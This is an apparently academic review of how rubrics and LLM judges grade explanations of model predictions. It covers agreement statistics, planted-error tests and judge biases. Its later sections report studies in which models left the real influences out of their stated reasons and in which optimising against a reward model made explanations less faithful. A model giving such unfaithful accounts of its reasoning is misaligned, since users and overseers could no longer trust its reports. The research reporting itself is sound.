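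*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy among nine ways that rubrics fail. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a useful test for redundancy, in which a tester edits a response so that it passes or fails one item and counts how many other items change. For example, a tester could delete only the claim about stress and grade the explanation again. If four marks against it disappear, the same fault was counted four times.

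Some overlap may be useful. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) deliberately keeps similar criteria when a language model proposes them from different roles, because the agreement may mean that a criterion is important. Overlap also makes the overreach score partly reflect severity. For example, "Stress may have played a part" gets neither of the two confidence marks, so it scores 0.125 instead of 0.25. But this weighting depends on how many items happen to describe a fault, and choosing the weights deliberately would be better.

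Weighting the items equally also makes overreach look rarer than it is, because the four timing items make up a quarter of the score and the models almost never made timing errors. Without those items, StudentLife's 0.168 would be about 0.22. Comparisons between models would hardly change.

Aich and colleagues also calculate how much credit a response keeps after failing one core requirement. With 16 equally weighted items, it keeps 15/16, or 94%, which seems too generous if the failure is an invented cause. Unequal weights can be worse. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the heavier weights went to requirements that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential. The simplest remedy is to report the unsupported-cause item separately alongside the total.

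### Yes/no items or scales

With yes/no items, graders don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review, reports that raters in some studies struggled to distinguish neighbouring points on a scale, and recommends splitting broad concepts into specific items. *AutoChecklist* (2026) makes a similar argument about LLM judges.

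On a yes-or-no item, an explanation with one unsupported cause gets the same mark as an explanation with five. A scale could distinguish them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and language models agreed most on the one from 0 to 5. Even on that scale, the reliability of the language models was only 0.573 for judging summaries, compared with 0.969 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Judging overreach is probably more like judging summaries. Counting the unsupported causes would show how serious the overreach is without requiring a scale.

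It would also help to allow a third answer besides "yes" and "no". The question "Does the explanation fail to acknowledge gaps?" gets a "no" both when no evidence is missing and when the explanation carefully lists every gap. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, lets the judge answer that it cannot assess an item.

Autorubric also asks about each item in a separate call to the judge, while the judge in the overreach study graded a whole spreadsheet of explanations on all 16 items at once. This difference could affect the grades. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded medical conversations using both procedures. Its verdicts on single items agreed 89% of the time, but the full set of verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be more consistent. With separate calls,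 Zhu and colleagues would have needed 238,752 calls instead of at most 14,922.

### Using only the supplied evidence

Zhu and colleagues told the judge not to use outside knowledge, clinical assumptions or common sense to "rescue or strengthen" an explanation. Otherwise, a judge might accept stress as the cause simply because students are often stressed. Under this rubric, "She was stressed" can be plausible and still fail. By contrast, a rule set about expected evidence uses domain knowledge to determine what counts as support.

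The instruction is too strict if the judge follows it literally. Suppose the records show two hours of sleep, and the explanation is that the student moved less because she was tired. To accept this, the judge has to know that people who sleep badly tend to move less. Without any outside knowledge, the judge would find every cause unsupported, and the first item would only test whether the explanation names a cause. A better instruction would let the judge use general knowledge to connect recorded facts, but not to add unrecorded ones.

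The judge must also accept the evidence as given. In one published GLOBEM case, the records show a student sleeping 25.67 hours on a single day, which the processing flagged as *poor* sleep. No rubric item covers whether the evidence makes sense, so an explanation could repeat this figure without penalty.

Judges don't always follow such instructions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges that added their own requirements. In one example, the rubric specified a language for the answer, but the judge accepted English because the user had written in English.

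### A refusal gets a perfect score

All 16 items describe faults, so an explanation that makes no claims will have almost no faults to mark. A program that printed "The data cannot show why this day was unusual" for all 829 days would score about 0, better than all three models.

Low scores are therefore ambiguous. Llama's 0.016 on E3 evidence amounts to about one marked item for every four explanations. Zhu and colleagues interpret its low scores as a sign that it stays closer to the record, though they acknowledge that an explanation that does so is not necessarily correct, useful or complete. The scores might also be low because a model with three billion parameters, given a long block of data, just lists the readings.

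The rubric needs at least one item that gives credit. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes both positive and negative criteria in its rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that scores them separately. A suitable item would be "Does the explanation report specific evidence from that day that bears on the anomaly, beyond restating it?" The table shows the marks a reasonable grader might give three possible replies about u32 on this item.

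| Reply | Overreach items marked | Reports relevant evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "The data cannot show why this day was unusual." | 0 | No |
| "Activity was very low, and the student slept for nearly 14 hours, more than usual. Nothing in the records shows why." | 0 | Yes |
| "Activity was very low because the student was stressed." | 4 | No |

The item works better as a condition that an explanation must meet before its overreach score counts. If it were a seventeenth item with equal weight, a refusal would lose only 1/17 of the marks. The item shouldn't require an explanation to name a cause, because that would reward guessing on days when the data support none.

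This still wouldn't catch a model that lists readings when the data do contain a reason. To test for that, a researcher could add some days with a known cause, such as a note about a sprained ankle, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### A rubric that does not judge truth

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) included in their rubric the condition that an explanation must say something substantive. The rubric is for grading explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions, and they tried it on 26,000 explanations by people and six language models. The tasks were common-sense reasoning, spotting fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays.

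The grader asks yes/no questions in a fixed order. An explanation must state the chosen answer and give a reason, or the grader classes it as "None" and stops. An explanation that does both is a "commentary", which is good if it passes six checks, including grammar, conciseness and coherence. A good commentary that also cites evidence becomes a "justification", which is good if the evidence is plausible. Emotional or persuasive language can then raise it to an "argument", which must make the writer's stance clear.

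The grader checks conciseness before evidence, so a single redundant sentence makes an explanation a bad commentary and its evidence is never checked. Lack of conciseness was the main reason language models' explanations failed.

The two rubrics can give opposite grades to the same explanation. Suppose a model explains low activity by writing "Activity was low because the student was stressed about a deadline the next day". *Rubrik's Cube* would count this as a good justification because it is clear and brief and cites plausible evidence. It also allows evidence from general knowledge, which Zhu and colleagues told their judge not to use. Their rubric would mark the same sentence for an unsupported cause and an inferred state of mind. A refusal would get "None" under *Rubrik's Cube* and a perfect score under Zhu and colleagues' rubric.

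Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say they do not intend their rubric to evaluate whether explanations are true. They kept explanations of wrong answers in the collection and rated few explanations as bad. The language models chose the right grade only 48% of the time on the essay task, so presumably many of the well-rated explanations for that task supported a wrong grade.

They also considered fidelity (faithfulness), but left it out because it concerns the inner workings of AI models and they wanted a general-purpose rubric. Zhu and colleagues don't measure it either. Their judge compares the text with the student's records, so it can show that nothing in them supports "stress", but it can't show why the language model wrote it.

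## Testing whether graders agree and whether they catch errors

Another grader might have marked the explanation of u32's day differently, and another rule writer might have listed different sensors for "bathing". Disagreement can arise between the people who write the rules, between the people who apply them, and between people and the LLM judge that replaces them. A program that applies a mechanical rule by looking up sensors in a table gives the same answer every time, so only agreement between the rule writers needs testing.

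### Two experts, two tables

To test a table of expected evidence, two people who know the domain can each build one from the same floor plan and label definitions, without seeing each other's work or any explanations. A tester then measures how much the tables overlap and regrades every explanation with each table.

Suppose a second expert had written a table for the Milan home. This expert is invented, but each change from the published table reflects a real doubt about it. Two papers place M013 in the bedroom, M025 is the closet sensor, and T001 is the thermostat near the stove.

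| Activity | Published list | Second expert's list |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing | M013, M017, M018 | M017, M018, M025 |
| Sleep | M019, M020, M021, M024, M028 | The same, plus M013 |
| Cook | M012, M014, M015, M016, M022, M023, D003 | The same, plus T001 |
| The other five | As published | The same |

With eight activities and 33 sensors, each expert makes 264 yes-or-no decisions. The two experts differ on four, so they agree on 98.5%. But most of that agreement is on obvious cases, such as leaving the front door off the "sleep" list. A more informative measure is the number of entries that appear in both experts' tables divided by the number that appear in at least one. This is 38/42, or 90%, across all activities, but only 2/4, or 50%, for "bathing".

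Regrading shows whether the differences between the tables matter. An explanation of "bathing" that lists only sensor M013 passes under the first table and fails under the second, while one that lists only the closet does the reverse. If there were ten of each, the pass rate would be the same under both tables even though 20 verdicts had changed. The tester should therefore count changed verdicts as well as compare pass rates, and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same. The second table accepts the stove thermostat, so it would probably raise LIME's pass rate.

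The experts can settle some differences by checking facts, such as where M013 is. For differences of judgment, such as whether a closet is evidence of bathing, the tester could grade once with only the entries both experts chose and once with the entries either expert chose, and report the range.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

When people apply the rules, the simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of explanations that two graders mark the same way. Two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e. As *DeepSurvey* (2026) explains, the chance figure comes from how often each grader uses each mark:

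κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Here is an illustration with invented counts for 200 explanations:

| | Both graders say "yes" half the time | Both say "yes" 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "yes" | 75 | 135 |
| Both mark "no" | 75 | 15 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
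| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.22 |

In the last column, each grader says "no" to 40 explanations, but only 15 get a "no" from both. Raw agreement is still high because "yes" is so common.

Raw agreement is often much higher than chance-corrected agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports raw agreement of 0.827 between people judging chatbot answers, but only 0.478 after correcting for chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

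Cohen's kappa is for two graders who sort items into categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha is more general and can handle any number of graders, missing marks and different kinds of scale. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5 with evenly spaced points, alpha normally squares the distance between two marks, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. With two graders, yes/no marks and nothing missing, alpha and kappa nearly coincide. Alpha is also 0.22 for the last column above.

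By a common convention, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". But when a mark is rare, kappa can be low or undefined even if graders almost always agree. If two graders each find a timing error in two of 100 explanations, but not in the same ones, they agree on 96% and have a kappa of −0.02. If neither finds any, they agree on every explanation, but kappa is 0/0. It is therefore best to publish the counts as well as kappa.

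**Graders can agree perfectly and all be wrong about the model.** Two people who follow the published table will pass every "bathing" explanation that cites the shower and fail every one that cites only the closet, so their kappa will be 1. If the classifier relies on the closet sensor alone, every one of those grades will be wrong as a judgment of faithfulness.

### Two co-authors and 100 explanations

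In Zhu and colleagues' study, two co-authors independently graded 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach and, on average, 86.3% of the time on individual items. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.817 and differed by an average of 0.091.

The paper doesn't report kappa or how often each co-author found overreach, so we can't calculate kappa from the 75% agreement. It could be 0.50, 0.22 or another value, depending on those rates.

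The 86.3% agreement is also weaker than it looks. If the co-authors always agreed on the four timing items, which the judge almost never marked, they agreed on the other 12 only about 82% of the time. Across all 16 items, 86.3% agreement means about 2.2 disagreements per explanation, while the judge marked about 1.9 items per explanation in the full collection. If the co-authors marked items as rarely as the judge did, kappa across all item marks would be roughly 0.35.

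Total scores hide some of the disagreement because opposite differences cancel out. If one co-author marks an unsupported cause and the other marks an inferred illness, their totals match. This is why the difference of 0.091 in total scores equals only about 1.5 items, although the co-authors disagreed on 2.2. Correlation can also hide disagreement, since a grader who always marks two more items than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague.

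Random disagreements of this size matter a lot to anyone using the score of a single explanation, but less for the paper's main comparisons, where they tend to average out over thousands of explanations.

More importantly, Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the judge agreed with either co-author, even though all the published scores are the judge's. They could have made this comparison without any new grading, because the judge had already graded all 100 explanations. They describe the co-authors' grading as a check on whether people could interpret the rubric, and suggest that future work report agreement by item and try other judges.

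### How closely LLM judges match people

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *DeepSurvey* reports both for experts comparing machine-written literature surveys. The judge agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.646 between an expert and the judge and 0.696 between two experts. The average kappa between an expert and random marks was about 0.

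Average agreement can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge. *SimXAI* (2026), which studies a conversational system for explaining models, found about 90% raw agreement on whether a reply was faithful to the explanation tool's output, but agreement was only 76.6% on whether a question about heart-rate predictions depended on earlier conversation.

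*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) grades explanations of small parts of a model's internal computation. Two people grading the description reached a weighted kappa of 0.802, but the judges reached only 0.48 with people on whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on that item, and the paper sensibly advises against using it as a headline score.

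Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they agree with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three models to rate how trustworthy models' self-explanations were. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings had a correlation of 0.862, but Gemma3-27B's had almost no correlation with either. None of the three judges' ratings correlated significantly with the results of a user study, although the reported p-values suggest that this comparison used only about a dozen data points, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

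A judge's ratings of faithfulness can agree well with people's without measuring faithfulness. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, including faithfulness. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with people's. For a single prediction, the judge received the output, some feature values, the type of model and the explanation. It never ran the model, so it could only guess whether the model had used those features. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say they don't treat the ratings as a direct substitute for human assessments.

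### Planting errors on purpose

A tester can check whether a grader catches errors by inserting some into the explanations. Sivalingam and colleagues did this with 500 artificial time series, each with a question and three explanations. In one example, the series jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, a rise of about 451.5%.

| Explanation | How they made it | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True values inserted into a template | A 451.51% rise at step 35 |
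| Partly correct | Numbers altered by up to 15% either way | A 470.4% rise at step 35 |
| Incorrect | A denial, wrong time, wrong category or reversed direction | No significant anomaly, with the largest deviation near step 40 |

Each judge received the raw numbers. In the ranking task it chose the best of the three explanations, and in the scoring task it labeled one explanation at a time as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on either task.

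| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Ranked correctly | Scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. But the first column isn't a fair comparison, because guessing gets a third of the rankings right but would almost never produce a correct explanation. In the scoring task, which is closer to how people use judges, Llama and Haiku did no better than guessing. None of the six is a leading model, so stronger judges would probably do better.

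Performance also varied widely by question type. Qwen ranked correctly 96% of the time when a series had one spike, but only 38% of the time when it had to identify the largest of several. On changes in volatility, the six judges ranked correctly between 36% and 62% of the time. In a separate task, they had to list every anomaly in a series, and the best model got the number of anomalies right only 45% of the time. A judge that can't count the anomalies will struggle to notice when an explanation omits one.

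The benchmark has a flaw that could make the judges look better than they are. Sivalingam and colleagues deliberately wrote the incorrect explanations in wordy, hedged language, while the other two versions follow short templates. A judge that ignored the data, rejected the wordy explanation and guessed between the other two would get 50% of the rankings right. In the scoring task, a judge that labeled every wordy explanation "incorrect" and the rest "correct" would be right 67% of the time. Only Qwen scored higher. We don't know that any judge used this shortcut, but we can't rule it out from this test. Writing all three versions in the same style would fix the problem.

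A tester could plant errors in smart-home explanations in the same way, by replacing the shower with the pantry, moving an event by an hour, or adding a towel that isn't in the record. The tester should report how often the grader catches each kind of error and how often it rejects explanations with no error. Rules need the same test, because the one-sensor rule misses any planted sensor when the explanation also mentions a listed one.

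These tests measure whether a grader detects conflicts with the data or with common sense. Checking whether it detects unfaithful explanations requires a model whose reasons the tester already knows.

### What sways a judge besides the evidence

**Length and detail.** *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges tended to give longer answers higher scores on every quality it measured. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges of answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. When this preference misled them in 32% of cases, their accuracy was above 65%, but when it misled them in half of cases, they did only slightly better than guessing. An explanation that invents a towel or pill could therefore score higher because the invention adds detail.

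*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. LLM judges may or may not share this weakness with human graders. A tester could check by planting errors and varying the confidence of the wording separately from its accuracy. In the time-series benchmark, the wrong explanations were also the hedged ones, so preferring confident wording would have raised a judge's score.

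Judges can favour their own text even on yes/no items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used items that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or a piece of code passed a test. On the coding items, eight of 12 judges were significantly more likely to pass their own failing outputs than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

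In a medical benchmark with more subjective items, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on items that describe faults. All 16 of Zhu and colleagues' items describe faults. But Zhu and colleagues used a Claude model as the judge, and no Claude model wrote any of the explanations, so they avoided the most direct form of self-preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate one another's choices. With no names attached, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This is compatible with the earlier result if judges favour writing that resembles their own, because the sets contained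 no text written by the models and therefore no writing style to recognise.

Labels affected scores regardless of who had actually chosen the set. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets described as "your own selection" than to sets described as coming from another language model. The average difference was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. With research proposals, the same labels raised the overall score but lowered the score for feasibility, so a tester can't correct for the effect by subtracting a constant.

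### Running the check

**Sample size.** With 75% agreement on 100 explanations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 82%. With 400 explanations, it narrows to about 71% to 79%. Rare faults need larger samples. Under the open prompt, Zhu and colleagues' judge marked only about 2% to 4% of the missing-context items, so a random 100 explanations would contain only a few examples of each fault. The tester can include more explanations with rare faults, but must then reweight the results because kappa depends on how common a mark is. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) used a stratified sample of 192 explanations of image classifications, and two of three annotators graded each one.

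**Blinding.** Graders should not know which method or model produced an explanation. Deleting the name may not be enough, because only LIME+ reports durations in the Milan home, so a sentence that mentions them reveals the method. If the tester isn't grading the wording, putting all the explanations into one template hides such clues. An LLM judge is a safer choice if it comes from a different family than the model that wrote the explanations. Graders also need to work independently. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), human raters worked from the same prompt as the judge but couldn't see its labels or each other's.

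The tester should calculate agreement before the graders discuss anything, because discussion will raise it. The tester should also state in advance how the graders' marks will be combined. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both people flag it, which is lenient towards the text, while the study of circuit explanations uses a stricter rule and takes the lower of two scores.

Many disputes between graders come from vague instructions, which are best found before the real grading starts. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) describe how four legal experts prepared to grade explanations of predicted human rights rulings. The experts labeled three pilot cases independently, met to resolve their disagreements, and revised the guidelines. They then did this in three more rounds of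 four, two and three cases. Much of the work went into defining when a passage "supports" a conclusion, which a rule about expected evidence also has to define.

For every rubric item, a tester should report the sample size, raw agreement, kappa, a confidence interval, and how often the people and the judge said "yes". *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), which grades explanations of forecasts, reports these figures for each judge. The tester can then rank the items by how well people and language models agreed on them, as *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) does for a checklist used to appraise studies. Kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 with the old checklist and from 0.41 to 0.72 with a revised one, though the revised checklist was also tried on additional sets of studies. After rewriting an item, the tester should check it on new explanations, since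 graders will remember what they decided about the old ones.

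## How explanations earn high grades without describing the model

Grades can mislead anyone who reads them as a description of the model, even if graders agree on every explanation and catch every planted error. The rules state what *should* support a label, but the model may have used something else. An explanation can therefore pass even though it misdescribes the model, and an accurate explanation of a flawed model can fail.

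How much this matters depends on how often models rely on evidence outside the rules. A defender of rule-based grading can't assume that an accurate model uses roughly the right evidence, because a shortcut such as the closet sensor may predict baths very well. Sun warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide this kind of spurious correlation.

### An explainer that sees only the label

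The **label-only baseline** is a lookup table that holds one fixed explanation for each label. For "bathing" it always names sensor M017, and for "work" it always names M007. Its only input is the predicted label, so it has no access to the model or the sensor data. The lists that Das and colleagues published for the Milan home are enough to calculate its grade.

| Explainer | Passes the one-sensor rule |
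|---|---|
| Label-only lookup table | 100% |
| SHAP | 92.2% |
| Anchors | 87.4% |
| LIME+ | About 73% |
| LIME | 64.1% |
| Three random sensors | 38% on average |

The lookup table never fails, so it scores higher than every real method. If an explanation came from either SHAP or the table, a pass would multiply the odds that it came from SHAP by 0.922, making SHAP slightly less likely. A single fail would show that it came from SHAP.

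Stricter thresholds don't help. Requiring every cited sensor to be on the list cuts the chance baseline to 0.3%, but the lookup table still passes because it cites only listed sensors. The Explanation Score gives the table a perfect 1 for the same reason.

A grounding check, which requires that the cited sensor fired, helps a little because the table fails whenever the resident uses a different bathroom. But a slightly better program could read the log and cite any listed sensor that fired. It would still use no information about the model, and it would fail only when no listed sensor had fired.

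Anyone with a rule set can run this test by writing one baseline explanation per label, mixing these with the other explanations, and grading them all the same way. For free text, a language model given only the label can write the baseline explanations. If they score as well as explanations from the methods under study, the methods' high scores are no evidence that their explanations describe the model.

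Shuffling the real explanations among inputs with the same predicted label would also be a useful test. If the grades barely fall, the grader isn't rewarding anything specific to the input.

### Language models know what usually goes with a label

A language model can behave much like the lookup table because it was trained on so much text about what people do in kitchens and bathrooms. It can give sensible reasons for the label "taking medicines" without any data. When the data don't fit the label, it can often produce an explanation that connects them.

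*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* tests LLMExplainer, which takes the activity that DeXAR predicted and the sensor states that mattered most to the prediction, and turns them into a paragraph. LLMExplainer has no access to the classifier or the rest of the sensor data. Its prompt instructs it not to add inferences that the data don't directly support.

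DeXAR misclassified a hot meal as "taking medicines" because someone was on the couch with the television on. DeXAR's template just lists these facts, and most readers would notice that they don't fit the label. LLMExplainer's explanation presented the television as a reason for the label, claiming that it often indicates "a relaxed environment where someone might take their medicines".

In the user survey, 123 people rated explanations for the MARBLE dataset and 124 rated explanations for one home in the UCI ADL dataset. For each activity, they saw one prediction with three explanations and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. LLMExplainer got the highest ratings and DeXAR's templates got the lowest, although both used the same sensor evidence. The language model had no more information about the classifier than the templates did, so its higher ratings can't mean that its explanations described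 the classifier more accurately.

The paper's warning about over-reliance is based on three wrong predictions, including the one about the hot meal. The paper doesn't measure over-reliance, and its survey included only correct predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

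Rule-based grades don't reveal such errors either, because the rules apply to the *predicted* label. That is how DeXAR++ with Prototypes could score 0.91 on its wrong predictions.

The paper suggests several remedies, such as giving the language model the full window of sensor data or having a second language model check each claim. These could reduce invented details, but they wouldn't show whether the classifier had used the remaining details.

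### Confidence from the wrong explanation

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written explanations help a reader judge a prediction. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for 60 forecasts into short narratives. The same two language models also stood in for the readers. One task was to guess which of four ranges the size of each forecast's error fell into.

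| What the reader saw besides the data | Correct guesses | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The narrative for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A narrative for a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right and wrong narratives had statistically indistinguishable effects on confidence. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. However, the increase was only about 0.1 points, and for the wrong narratives it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

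Lukassen and colleagues found a larger effect in another experiment, in which they altered the past consumption figures so that the forecasts were no longer trustworthy. Readers without a narrative flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable, while readers with one flagged only 15%. The narratives were based on SHAP values for the altered inputs, so they may well have described the model correctly, but they made suspicious forecasts sound reasonable. The experiment can't show whether language models would react the same way as people.

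### Experts approve the reasoning

Experts should be harder to impress. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as pumps and chillers. A typical question gives the conditions that set off an alarm and asks for the most likely cause.

Five experts rated 27 explanations by the model mistral-large from 0 to 10, judging whether each used the right engineering knowledge and followed the reasoning a technician would use. Most ratings were favourable. In one case, a chiller was switched off but had drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The explanation attributed this to an oil heater, on the grounds that some auxiliary component was probably using the power, and the expert rated the explanation 10.

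The experts did not always agree. Weighted kappa between pairs ranged from 0.22 to 0.28, which De Silva and colleagues call moderate, though it is well below the range usually given that label. They attribute much of the spread to one outlying expert. Disagreement was high for pumps, boilers and power distribution units, where the experts expected different amounts of detail. Explanations about plate-and-frame heat exchangers scored lower because they left out practical knowledge of the equipment.

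A pump question shows what such knowledge adds. The output of the pump's motor drive equalled its daily average, but the pressure had been off target for two hours. The model took the steady output as a sign of "stable and expected load conditions" and blamed the pressure sensors. The expert gave this explanation a 2, because the rule exists to catch a drive that should be changing speed and isn't. It probably sounds as good to a layperson as the explanation about the oil heater.

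De Silva and colleagues then reversed the comparisons in the conditions and added the option "None of the above". In the chiller example, "more than 5 kW" would become "less than 5 kW". Low power draw needs no explanation when a chiller is off, so the oil heater would no longer be the answer.

| Model | Kept the original answer | Chose "None of the above" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% |
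| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% |

When the test was later extended to eight models, none chose the correct option more than 24% of the time. If a model gives the same answer when the comparison is reversed, the comparison probably didn't determine the answer, even if the model's explanation cites it.

The experts approved mistral-large's reasoning, but we can't conclude that the model ignores its own stated reasons, because it was not among the eight models that took the inversion test. Two smaller models from the same family failed badly, so it might have failed too, but nobody has published that result. The test may also be a bit harsh, since some questions ask for the option that "MOST likely" gives the reason, which implies that one of the listed causes is right.

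The benchmark also includes something close to a label-only baseline, a program with no engineering knowledge that picks the option whose wording is most similar to the question. The best version averaged 52.7% across equipment types, compared with 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. When De Silva and colleagues increased the number of options from four to ten, this program beat 14 of the 29 language models. But the top models do more than match words. Removing the words that linked a question to just one option lowered the scores of the four leading models by only about two percentage points.

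### Stated reasons that omit the real one

When a language model explains its own prediction, no second system has to guess at the reasons. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether such explanations can be trusted, using a method that later researchers have adopted. The tester adds a cue to the input, confirms that it changes the model's answer, and checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

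*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. In one example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan application, although the financial details were identical. A rule set for loan decisions would presumably list income and debt, so an explanation that cited only these would pass.

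In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra questions along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. Its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher than when the book contained an unrelated solution. The share of explanations that mentioned using the book rose by only 1.6 points. A grader who checked the explanations for clear and correct algebra would have had no reason to fail them for leaving out the book.

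Ferreira and colleagues count an explanation as unfaithful if the model gets the answer right only when the solution is present and the explanation doesn't mention using it. This was true of 24.8% of the answers. Some of these cases are probably due to chance. Having the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points, so the model must also have got at least 6.7% of the questions right only when the solution was absent, which copying can't explain. The 18.1-point gain is still large.

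### Choosing explanations by their grade

High grades can mislead even if every explanation method is designed to describe the model. A developer who compares several methods and keeps the one with the highest grade will favour the one whose output is most like the lookup table's. If the classifier relies on the closet sensor, an attribution method that accurately reports this will get a low grade, and the developer will discard it.

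*NEURON* shows how much presentation alone can change a grade. On criteria meant to reflect human judgment, its SHAP output scored 0.558 overall and 0.270 for "sensemaking". Narratives written from that output by a language model scored 0.807 and 0.793. The narratives are probably easier for a clinician to use. But their information about the model came from SHAP, and they left a little of it out, so their higher scores can't mean that they describe the model better.

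Lukassen and colleagues had also chosen their set-up by grade, in an earlier study that compared forecasting models, attribution methods and prompts by the quality of the resulting text. They preferred one forecasting model partly because its explanations scored higher. The combination they chose produced no significant gain in accuracy on any of the five tasks.

The same problem arises when a grader chooses among explanations from a single model. Ferreira and colleagues had Llama fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about people in various professions and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Without any training, they used a reward model, which scores how good a response is, to select the best of 16 responses. This raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The answers also depended more on the profession. Replacing it with a neutral word made a difference of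 20.9 points, up from 7.6. The share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype rose by only 7 points.

### Training on the grade

Training builds this kind of selection into the model. Ferreira and colleagues used the reward model to rank Llama's responses, then trained Llama to make the highest-ranked ones more likely. The reward model's only input was the text, so it couldn't detect whether an explanation was true.

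They also tried giving the reward model more information. They ran Llama again without the forbidden cue, and if its answer no longer matched the cue, they added a sentence to the response to state that Llama had used it. The table gives the share of explanations they counted as unfaithful with the larger of two reward models.

| Task | Before training | Trained on the text alone | Trained with the added admission |
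|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 24.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| Pronouns | 13.7% | 20.8% | 12.3% |

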